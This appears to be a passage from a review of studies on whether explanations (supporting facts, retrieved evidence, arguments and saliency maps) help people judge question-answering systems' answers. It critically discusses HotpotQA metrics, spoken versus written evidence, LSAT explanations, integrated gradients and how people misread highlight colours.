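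| Answers and facts | Joint-F1 | Answers accepted | Utility | Consistency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, marked facts | 1.00 | 96% | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83 |
| Right answers, every sentence | 0.12 | 80% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 86 |
| Right answers, random facts | 0.00 | 66% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Random answers, marked facts | 0.02 | 4% | 5.4 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Random answers, random facts | 0.00 | 2% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23 |

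Raters accepted 96% of the right answers when they saw the marked facts, but 66% when they saw random ones. One rater commented that they considered every answer incorrect until the system proved it. The low acceptance rates for wrong answers are less informative, because those answers were random strings of words from the text, which are easy to reject whichever facts are shown with them.

The last three systems in the table all have a Joint-F1 close to zero, but raters gave them very different utility scores. They gave 5.4 to the system that showed the marked facts with random answers, presumably because the facts showed that the answers were wrong. This supports the 2020 objection that a score that depends on the answer being right undervalues explanations that help people see when it is wrong.

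### How weak is the relation?

Schuff and colleagues compared proxy scores with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. τ runs from −1 to 1, and most of the correlations were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, and joint-F1 shared no factor with any human rating.

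These results are very uncertain. With 15 systems, a τ of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, which is consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. Fifteen systems is also a very small sample for a factor analysis.

A separate calculation from the published averages for the ten leaderboard systems gives a τ between joint-F1 and the ratings of 0.54 for correctness, 0.42 for consistency and −0.02 for utility. With ten systems, chance alone produces a τ beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. The data therefore suggest that raters accept more answers from higher-ranked systems, but it is unclear whether they find the explanations more useful.

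Having only five raters per system adds noise. Seven of the ten leaderboard systems have average utility ratings between 6.14 and 6.34. Each average would be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction even if the system's 125 ratings were independent, which they are not, because they come from five people. The order of these seven systems is therefore mostly due to chance. The usability scores are also noisy. Seven leaderboard systems scored higher than the annotations themselves, which had perfect answers and facts.

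Raters did not agree closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 for correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted subjective opinions, which naturally differ. That is reasonable, but disagreement still makes an average over five people imprecise. They also show by simulation that the correlations stabilize after about 20 questions. This eases concern about the choice of questions, but it does not make up for the small number of raters and systems.

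The study is also a poor test of LocA. Schuff and colleagues did not have the positions of the answers, so they searched for the answer's text in the returned facts. One system, S2G-large, got a LocA of only 0.12, although its supporting-fact F1 was 0.88 and raters gave it 6.1 for consistency. All three S2G systems on the leaderboard list have nearly the same low value, about what random answers get. The most likely cause is that these systems write their answers differently, for example in their use of capital letters, which would make the text search fail.

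A weak correlation with ratings would not prove that joint-F1 is a bad measure of usefulness, because utility and consistency ratings measure people's opinions, not their performance. The 2020 study measured performance directly, but with only three systems. Neither study had a group that saw the answers without supporting facts, so neither shows how much the facts help.

Schuff and colleagues recommend using several scores without combining them into one. A system shares first place if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When they applied this rule to the human measures, eight of the 15 systems tied for first, including the one that gave random answers with marked facts. Raters dismissed its answers quickly and with moderate effort, which counted in its favour. Schuff and colleagues warn that the ranking becomes meaningless when there are too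 many measures for the number of systems, and six measures for 15 systems may already be too many.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people make it their target. For HotpotQA, it predicts that joint-F1 might track helpful explanations at first, but less well once developers design their systems to raise it. Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlations between joint-F1 and the human ratings over successive twelve-month windows of leaderboard submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak or negative for every rating except usability. Schuff and colleagues read this decline as support for Goodhart's law.

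The decline may also have occurred because scores moved closer together as systems improved, and a correlation shrinks when scores vary less. Among the five leaderboard systems in the study with the lowest joint-F1, scores range from 0.45 to 0.66, and τ with consistency is 0.8. Among the five with the highest, scores range only from 0.71 to 0.77, and τ is −0.4. Five systems are far too few to trust either number, but one would expect this pattern if joint-F1 no longer distinguished between good systems.

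People did not rate the top systems' explanations worse, which they probably would have if developers had raised joint-F1 at the expense of explanation quality. The first-placed system had the highest usability score of all 15 and one of the highest consistency ratings. The evidence is consistent with joint-F1 becoming less informative near the top of the leaderboard, but it does not show that pursuing a higher score did any harm.

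### Other automatic scores

Automatic scores are still the usual way to evaluate explanations. All nine people interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such evaluations, said that automated judges and metrics are becoming popular. They also found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found a similar result to the HotpotQA studies for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Common automatic metrics correlated only weakly with people's ratings of these explanations, and combining several metrics brought no reliable improvement.

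*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, cites work in which language models used as judges matched human judgments better than older metrics did. The correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods.

A score that ranks whole systems well may still be a poor guide to the quality of a single explanation. *CUS-QA* (2025) found a gap of this kind when it compared automatic scores with human judgements of answers, though it did not study explanations. For questions about text, even simple word-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness when comparing systems, but they were less reliable for individual answers.

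## Evidence read aloud or shown on screen

Unlike the HotpotQA studies, *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) included groups that judged answers without any evidence. People judged answers more accurately when they also got evidence from Wikipedia, but the gain depended on its length and on whether they read or heard it. In a similar experiment with law school admission questions, adding explanations to a plain confidence score did not help.

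### Seven groups

The questions came from Natural Questions, as in the QED study. The answers came from Dense Passage Retrieval, a 2020 system that splits Wikipedia into passages of about 100 words. It turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and retrieves the passages whose vectors best match the question's. A second model then picks a short answer from one of those passages.

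González and colleagues presented the system as an assistant called Norby. One question was "How many seasons of Marco Polo are there?" The first group heard only the answer, "two". The second also heard that Norby was 41% confident. Three more groups heard the answer, the confidence, the title of a Wikipedia article and some evidence. One of these heard the sentence containing the answer, which reports that Netflix cancelled the series after two seasons. Another heard the whole passage around that sentence, and the third heard a one-sentence summary of the passage that the researchers wrote by hand. Of the last two groups, one read the sentence on a screen and the other read the passage.

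Each group had 75 crowdworkers, who each accepted or rejected 40 answers without searching the web. González and colleagues chose the questions so that half the answers were right. They discarded each person's first four judgements, as they had announced in advance.

| What people got | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
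| Spoken answer only | 57.2% | – | – | – | 10 |
| Spoken, with confidence | 68.1% | 76% | 40% | 0.97 | 9 |
| Spoken, with confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 85% | 34% | 1.46 | 24 |
| Spoken, with confidence and summary | 71.3% | – | – | – | 24 |
| Spoken, with confidence and paragraph | 70.4% | – | – | – | 45 |
| On screen, with confidence and sentence | 74.7% | 81% | 32% | 1.36 | 10 |
| On screen, with confidence and paragraph | 77.6% | 85% | 30% | 1.57 | 16 |

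The correct acceptance rates and d′ are approximate values calculated from the published accuracies and wrong acceptance rates. Dashes mark rates that the paper shows only in a chart.

The evidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the paragraph on screen, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with confidence alone. Leniency was about 0.2 to 0.3 in the four groups where it can be calculated, far below the roughly 0.7 in the QED study.

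The selection of questions probably made the evidence seem more helpful than it is. González and colleagues removed right answers whose evidence did not support them. One such answer named the actor who plays Oscar in *The Office*, but its evidence only described Oscar Nuñez as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. People would meet such cases in ordinary use and might reject the right answer. The researchers also removed wrong answers of an obviously wrong type, such as a place when the question asks for a date, which made the remaining errors harder to catch.

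González and colleagues preregistered five hypotheses, which makes it harder to fit a prediction to the results. However, the fourth hypothesis differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2020 preprint, they predicted that the summary would beat confidence alone, and in the published version they predicted that it would beat the spoken sentence. The data supported neither prediction.

### The bonus and the confidence score

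On top of a fixed $10, people earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer earned and cost nothing. If q is the chance that an answer is right, accepting it brings on average

15q − 15(1 − q) = 15(2q − 1) cents

so accepting pays only when q is above one half. Without the penalty, a crowdworker could have maximised the bonus by accepting everything. With it, accepting everything earns nothing, because half of the answers are wrong. The penalty had one gap: the final bonus could not fall below zero, so someone who was already well below zero had little left to lose.

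González and colleagues found the same pattern in people's bonuses as in their accuracy, but the bonuses are not separate evidence. With 18 right and 18 wrong answers, both measures depend on H − F, the rate at which people accepted right answers minus the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. The bonus is $2.70 × (H − F).

In real use, the gain from accepting a right answer and the loss from accepting a wrong one are often less equal. If accepting a wrong answer cost 45 cents, people should accept only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right, and a wrong acceptance rate of 30% would be expensive.

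The confidence score matters because it is a cheap alternative to an explanation. For it to be a fair one, the score has to be calibrated, which means that about 60% of the answers with a confidence of 60% are right. Neural networks often give badly calibrated scores. González and colleagues corrected theirs with temperature scaling, which divides the model's score z for each candidate answer by a constant t before turning the scores into probabilities:

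confidence in answer i = e^(zᵢ ÷ t) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ t) over all candidates j)

For example, if two candidates score 4 and 2, the better one gets a confidence of 88% when t is 1 and 73% when t is 2. Changing t doesn't change the candidates' ranking. The researchers calibrated the system's top ten candidates for each question.

Adding only a confidence score to the answer raised accuracy by 10.9 points. Everyone who got evidence also got the score, so comparing them with the answer-only group would count the score's effect as part of the evidence's effect. Accuracy with the spoken paragraph was 13.2 points higher than with the answer alone, but only 2.3 points higher than with the answer and score, a difference that was not statistically significant. The spoken sentence raised accuracy by a statistically significant 7.5 points over the answer and score.

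Given a calibrated confidence score and this bonus, a person who knew nothing else should accept only answers with a confidence above 50%. That rule would reject the answer to the *Marco Polo* question, which was right but had a confidence of 41%. The researchers may also have disturbed the calibration by selecting questions so that half the answers were right.

Nobody saw the confidence score on screen without evidence, so comparing the on-screen paragraph with confidence alone mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of reading instead of listening. This probably matters little, because a single number is easy to take in either way, but the study did not test it.

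### Reading and listening

People were about equally accurate whether they heard the sentence (75.6%) or read it (74.7%). With the paragraph, readers were right 77.6% of the time and listeners 70.4%, and the listeners took almost three times as long. On screen, the paragraph's lead over the sentence was small enough to be chance.

Listeners have to take in 30 to 40 seconds of speech in sequence and remember what matters, while readers can skip to the relevant part of a paragraph and return to it. People in the study could replay the audio, but González and colleagues cite research on language learners in which hearing a text again helped some listeners less than rereading it.

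The University of Tübingen describes an experiment with a similar result. People received a list of the most common symptoms of appendicitis, followed by the statement that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. They noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard the information than when they read it. The university suggests that this is partly because speech is hard to go back over, and partly because a human-like voice makes people feel that they are in a conversation, where they usually assume that what they hear is true.

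The hand-written summary was as short as the sentence, at about 15 seconds, but it led to significantly lower accuracy. González and colleagues think that it packed too much information into that time. In the *Marco Polo* example, the summary adds that the series lost $200 million, which doesn't help establish the number of seasons. The wording may also have mattered. Norby said it had "summarized" the summary but "found" the sentence, and people may trust a quotation more than a paraphrase.

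Helpfulness ratings reflected few of these differences. About half of the answer-only group found the responses helpful for deciding, compared with at least 80% of every other group and close to 90% of those who read the paragraph. Apart from the paragraph group, ratings were nearly the same for confidence alone as for any of the explanations, although accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 75.6%. Each person saw only one kind of response, so they could not compare it with the others.

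People's suggestions for improvement were more specific. Among those who heard the paragraph and gave usable feedback, 78% wanted it shorter. About half of the answer-only group wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. This could work, since *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) reports that changing how a result sounds according to the recogniser's confidence can help people notice errors in transcribed speech. Many people who got evidence wanted more than one source. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of factuality indicators for chatbots, similarly asked for "three different places, three different sources." These percentages are rough because the seven groups gave only 175 usable comments in total.

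### How evidence misled people

People accepted 30% of the wrong answers even with the paragraph on screen. They tended to make mistakes on the same questions. One annotator sorted these into types, so the share of each type depends on that person's judgement.

In 60 to 65% of the errors, the evidence made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked "Who is the patron saint of adoptive parents?", the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with a confidence of 37%. The evidence was a sentence that gave his birth name and described him as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. This made him a believable patron saint, but the sentence did not mention adoption. People did not need to know the right answer, Saint William of Perth, to see that the evidence did not support the system's answer. They seem to have asked whether the answer could be true instead of whether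 the sentence showed that it was.

Another 30 to 35% of the errors involved lexical overlap, which means that the evidence repeats words from the question. For example, the system answered 30, with a confidence of 60%, when asked "How many teams are in the MLB national League?" The evidence begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but the same sentence then adds the American League and states that each league has 15 teams. Many people accepted 30 even though the sentence gives the right answer, 15. The model had made the same mistake, and people can't reliably catch a system's errors when the same features of a text mislead both.

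In their preprint, González and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 5% to prior belief. Their example is the question "Where is the longest bone in the body found?", which the system answered with "femur" at 17% confidence. People who know that the femur is the longest bone may accept this answer without noticing that the question is about its location. The example is debatable because the evidence includes the femur's other name, "thigh bone", which gives its location.

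Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, which González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) define in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* as judging a statement by prior belief instead of logical strength. In their example, the premises are that all birds are animals and that no animals can fly, and the conclusion is that no birds can fly. The conclusion follows, but people call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

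Belief bias grows under time pressure, and crowdworkers earn more per hour by working faster. González, Rogers and Søgaard suggest paying for accuracy, using invented topics that nobody has beliefs about, and removing ambiguous questions, which people interpret according to what they already think. They point out that the QED study left such questions in. The spoken and visual study removed them, paid for accuracy and allowed up to 70 minutes for a task that took about 40.

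The true share of errors due to belief is probably higher than 3 to 5%. The annotator did not know what each person believed, and some of the plausible cases may also be due to belief, since people may find Saint Anthony a convincing answer because they have heard of him. The analysis also covers only wrong answers that people accepted, but belief bias can lead people to reject right answers that contradict what they think they know.

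### Law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had found no such benefit. They asked whether a person and an AI system working together can outperform either one alone, and whether explanations help. Most earlier studies had used systems that were much more accurate than people, so people could improve simply by agreeing with the system more often.

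One of their tasks used 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions require logical reasoning but no specialist knowledge. The system, based on the language model RoBERTa, got 65% of them right, and people working alone had scored 67% in a pilot. (The system's score is very low by current standards. The best models now answer the test without a single error, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*.)

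About 100 crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions. One group worked without the system's help. A second saw the system's recommended option and its confidence. The other three also saw explanations, either for the recommended option, for the system's top two options, or for one or two options depending on its confidence. Everyone earned 30 cents per right answer, with extra payments for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. Nobody could reach 85% just by following the system.

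No automatic method could write reasonable explanations for these questions at the time, so the researchers condensed the book's explanations of the right options to at most two sentences and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

The recommendation and confidence score raised people's accuracy by 20.1% relative to working alone. Adding an explanation brought no significant gain over confidence alone, whether it explained the recommended option (z = 0.43, p = 0.64) or varied with confidence (z = 0.16, p = 0.87). Explaining the recommended option helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

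The study could have missed a small gain. With 100 people per group and 20 questions each, chance alone makes the difference between two groups uncertain by about 3 points either way, and differences in people's ability add to that. A gain as large as the 7.5 points from the spoken sentence would probably have shown up.

People again liked explanations more than the results justified. When the system showed only its confidence, 45% of people found its help useful. The share was 63% to 66% in the two groups that saw explanations for a second option, one always and the other only when confidence was low. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of people's descriptions of how they had worked, and only 2% of those in the LSAT task mentioned using the explanations to check the system's reasoning.

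### Something new to check with

Evidence helped with Wikipedia questions, although arguments did not help with the LSAT. In the preprint, González and colleagues suggest that retrieved evidence helps by giving people new knowledge. This fits a more general argument that explanations help only when they let people check the answer. Few people know how many seasons *Marco Polo* had, but one sentence can tell them. An LSAT question already contains everything needed to answer it, so an argument for one option adds no facts, and the reader still has to solve the problem to know whether the argument is sound.

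The two kinds of explanation also differ in origin. Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for every option, so both right and wrong recommendations came with support. The sentence about Saint Anthony came from Wikipedia and wasn't written to defend the system's answer, and a careful reader can see that it doesn't support that answer.

This account also fits the small gains in the QED study, where everyone could read the whole passage and the explanations added no new text.

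But the Wikipedia and LSAT experiments can't establish the reason by themselves, because they also used different payments, different shares of right answers and different kinds of confidence score. The LSAT display rescaled the confidence in the top two options to add up to 100%, which inflates it whenever the system gives the other options any chance of being right. If the system gave its first two choices 50% and 30%, people would see 62.5% and 37.5%.

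*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) compared arguments and evidence within one task. Written arguments did not improve people's accuracy, but excerpts that other people had selected from the text did. This is better evidence for the proposed reason, because both cases used the same kind of question.

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) showed people evidence that left out a fact they needed to judge the system's answer. In one example, the system is asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. It answers Alicia Vikander and shows a passage about the film. The passage doesn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, which a reader has to know to catch the error.

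In one study, 95 people judged a BERT model's answers to HotpotQA questions, which took two paragraphs to answer. Each person judged seven right answers and three wrong ones. Some saw only the paragraph containing the answer, and others also saw the missing background. Those who saw the background accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 61% for those who didn't, and both groups accepted about 88% of the right answers. Overall accuracy was 77% with the background and 73% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant, partly because each person saw only three wrong answers.

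Another group saw useful background for some questions and an unhelpful paragraph on the same topic for others. They judged answers correctly 78% of the time with the useful background and 65% with the unhelpful paragraph, so more text alone does not explain the benefit. Most of the difference came from right answers, which people accepted 93% of the time with useful background and 74% without it. They accepted wrong answers 53% of the time with useful background and 60% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

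In the spoken and visual study, 40% of the commenters who had read the paragraph asked for the important sentences to be highlighted. Goyal and colleagues also tried this, but people still accepted 46% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% without highlights. The background also seems to have made people more confident in their wrong judgements. Their average confidence rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, although this result (p = 0.03) missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set to allow for the number of tests.

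## Saliency maps: highlighted words on SQuAD

Highlights can also come from the model that gave the answer. A saliency map of this kind is meant to show what influenced the answer as well as where to look in the text. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested such maps on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. People found the maps less helpful than highlights made by other people. They judged answers about as well with either kind of highlight as with none, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

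### How integrated gradients score a word

The answers came from a large version of BERT, with about 335 million parameters. BERT is a language model from 2018. It gives every word in the passage one score for being the first word of the answer and another for being the last. A saliency map divides the credit for these scores among the words the model read.

Pafla and colleagues made some of their maps with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the real input with a baseline that represents the absence of information. BERT represents each word as a vector, so the baseline was a set of zero vectors.

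A simpler method uses only the gradient at the real input. The gradient is how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. This method can miss an input that matters. Suppose a model's output equals x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. But x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

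Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following the straight line from the baseline to the real input and averaging the gradients along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For an input x with many numbers, a baseline x′ and a model output F, the score of the i-th number is

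scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral to within 5%, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its vector.

The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the real input and for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the real input. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. Another method raises one number at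 a time and averages over the two orders, which gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. The choice of baseline remains open, and a different baseline can give different scores.

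Pafla and colleagues averaged the scores for the first and last words of the answer, then coloured only the 15 words with the highest scores. This makes the map easier to read, but completeness no longer holds for what people see, because the map leaves out the scores of more than 100 other words.

They made a second set of maps with conservative LRP, which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. One map is for the question "What title was given to Genghis Khan posthumously?" BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the right answer is Khagan. The map highlights "posthumously declared", just before BERT's answer. This may well show why the model answered wrongly, since "posthumously" also appears in the question, but a hurried reader could take it as support for the answer.

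### Human and machine highlights

To compare the maps with human explanations, Pafla and colleagues had 40 people answer SQuAD questions and explain why their answers were right. For each question, people either highlighted words in the passage or wrote an explanation. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations, 60 of which only copied or paraphrased the passage. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the best way to explain an answer to this kind of question may be to point at it.

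People highlighted about 15 words on average, usually close together, while the saliency maps highlighted words scattered across the passage. When the person and the model were both right or both wrong, the overlap was 24% for integrated gradients and 22% for conservative LRP. When only one of them was right, it was 21% and 16%, respectively.

These figures are the average machine score of the words people highlighted. If the machine's score for a highlighted word is y, the overlap for that word is 1 − |1 − y|, which equals y. A map that marked exactly the same words in a pale colour would also have a low overlap, so the figures do not mean that about a fifth of the highlighted words were the same.

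Low overlap doesn't make a map wrong either, because people highlighted the words that justified their own answers, not the words that influenced BERT.

### Judging the answers

A new group of 136 people then took part in an error detection task with nine conditions. Each person saw eight questions with their passages and answers, and four of the answers were wrong. Everyone believed that the answers and explanations came from an AI system, even when people had written them. Those who judged all eight answers correctly earned an extra 50 pence.

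Five of the conditions shared one set of questions. One group saw no highlights, and another saw only the answer highlighted in the passage.

| Highlights | Correct judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 of 120 | 79% |
| Answer only | 86 of 120 | 72% |
| Made by people | 92 of 128 | 72% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 81% |

The differences between these groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The other four conditions used different questions and written explanations, some of which ChatGPT wrote, and their results did not differ significantly either.

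Across all nine conditions, people accepted 515 of the 544 right answers but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones. These counts give a correct acceptance rate of 95% and a wrong acceptance rate of 48%, and so a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a leniency of about 0.8. People were about as lenient as in the QED study. Pafla and colleagues report the counts by type of answer and by condition, but not by both together, so sensitivity can't be calculated for each kind of map.

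Each condition had only 15 or 16 people. Even if all their judgements were independent, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 11 points either way. Detecting a 5-point difference reliably would take about 150 people per condition. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study had too little power to find small effects or rule them out.

Four right and four wrong answers are also very few, so one odd question could shift the results. The human highlights were shown with people's answers, while the machine maps were shown with BERT's answers. The wrong answers could therefore differ between these conditions, which makes it harder to attribute any difference in the results to the highlights.

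### Helpfulness, trust and accuracy

Integrated gradients received the lowest helpfulness ratings of all the highlights, although the group that saw them had the highest raw score. On a five-point scale, people rated these maps about 1.2 points lower than human highlights, and they took longer to judge answers with the maps. People also rated conservative LRP maps significantly less helpful than human highlights, but human highlights were no better than marking the answer alone.

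Pafla and colleagues speculate that people read the passage more carefully when the map was little help, and so caught more mistakes. That is possible, but that group's lead was small enough that it could be due to chance.

People who trusted the AI more also tended to make more mistakes. Among the 106 people who saw explanations, trust correlated with performance at −0.38, and satisfaction and helpfulness each correlated with performance at about −0.25. Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma, because a convincing explanation helps when the answer is right but can lead people to accept a wrong one.

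However, suspicious participants were likely to do better under this design, because half of the answers were wrong and nobody told participants so. Participants accepted nearly all the right answers, so they differed mainly in how many wrong ones they accepted. In ordinary use, a more trusting person could do better. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge about 93% of answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 95% correctly.

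People also rated their trust after judging all eight answers. Those who had noticed several mistakes had good reason to give a low rating, so low trust may result from good performance as well as cause it.

### Explanation confirmation bias

People rated explanations as better and more helpful when the answer was right, whatever kind of explanation they saw. They rated human highlights as higher in quality than integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compared each map with their own idea of which words it should mark. They call this *explanation confirmation bias* and report that they did it themselves when they checked their machine maps before the study. They were pleased with maps that marked the words they would have marked and frustrated by the others.

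Someone who judges a saliency map by whether it looks as they expected is rating how plausible it is, and may reject a faithful map of a model that reasons strangely. This differs from belief bias, which concerns whether the person already believes the answer.

The evidence for the bias is indirect. Pafla and colleagues did not record which words each person expected to see, and people may have preferred human highlights just because those highlights made the answer easier to find. Researchers could test the bias directly by asking people to mark the important words first and then rate maps that match their choices to different degrees.

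In their work on belief bias, González and colleagues tested maps of a model that does reason strangely, a version of BERT they trained to find the last word of the question in the passage and give its first occurrence as the answer. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". A map that highlights this word reveals how the model works, even though it looks useless.

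In a forward simulation task, 123 people predicted the model's answers. After each question, they saw the model's actual answer, so they could learn from it. The table shows how often their predictions were correct.

| | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients worked best for the ordinary model, and plain gradients for the strange one. With only about ten people per condition, this difference between the models may not be reliable. The gain over no highlights is much larger, but some of it may come from maps that highlighted the answer. The people who saw no highlights may also have been less careful, since they gave the true answer for the ordinary model only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for people who saw integrated gradients.

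Even so, the strange model's maps helped people predict answers that they would not have given themselves. They may have been able to use the maps because they got feedback, whereas people in the SQuAD study never learned whether their judgements were right.

### How people read the colours

A map can also mislead people because they misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." The words had red backgrounds of different strengths, and people rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The researchers assigned the colours at random to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

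Colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, but other properties of the text also mattered:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings, probably because people considered them important themselves.
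- A word seemed less important when other words in the sentence had stronger colours.
- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

One participant could not see why a full stop would matter and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". As in explanation confirmation bias, the participant used personal judgement to answer a question about the model. Some people also treated a very pale colour as no colour. The SQuAD maps make this mistake more likely, because every word outside the top 15 looks as if it had no influence.

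Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real integrated gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that how important a word seems also depends on the words on either side of it.

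When Schuff and colleagues showed each score as a bar above the word, long words no longer seemed more important, but people still compared the scores within a sentence. The researchers also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors, which removed the drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

The ratings in these studies show that people can misread a perfectly faithful map, but not whether the misreadings would change a decision. None of the studies involved question answering.

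### Quiz players

Highlights may be more useful to people who know the subject. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time. The clues get easier, and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five.

Players teamed up with a computer that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for text similar to the question. It could show its ten best guesses with scores, excerpts from the text it had found, and highlights on the question's most important words. The highlighted words were those that also mattered in the matching text, so the highlights came directly from the search, whereas highlights for a neural network have to be estimated. The combination of aids each player saw varied from question to question.

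Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts (experts) and 600 from 30 crowdworkers (novices). Of the single aids, highlights helped the experts most and excerpts helped the novices most. Experts gained more from highlights and excerpts together, but novices did not, possibly because they had too much to read. Both groups answered earlier with highlights.

For example, one question described an essay by someone who refused to pay a poll tax to protest the Mexican-American War. The computer found a sentence about Thoreau with the same key words. Three experts who saw that sentence named *Civil Disobedience* before half of the question had appeared. No expert who didn't see it answered correctly before 72% of the question had appeared.

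With the computer's help, novices interrupted at about the same point as experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts played against each other and the novices played alone. The score also counts answers that players knew anyway, so it doesn't measure how well they judged the computer's guesses.

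This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, since the experts were playing a game they play for fun. The groups differed mainly in when they chose to answer, which a rating study would not have shown.

### Reading only what the rectangle contains

Some systems restrict what the model can use, so that the highlight is part of how it answers. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, which answers questions about images of documents. It first produces a heatmap of the regions that seem relevant to the question, then draws a rectangle around the predicted location of the answer, and then reads the answer using only the part of the page inside the rectangle.

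Any text the answer takes from the page must therefore come from inside the rectangle, which makes the rectangle faithful in one important respect. The answer depends only partly on the heatmap. Blanking out the heatmap's most relevant parts lowered the share of exactly right answers from 34% to 28%. The restriction also reduces accuracy. On a large collection of document questions, CoExVQA got 61% right, compared with 80% for an unrestricted system that also processes the page in finer detail.

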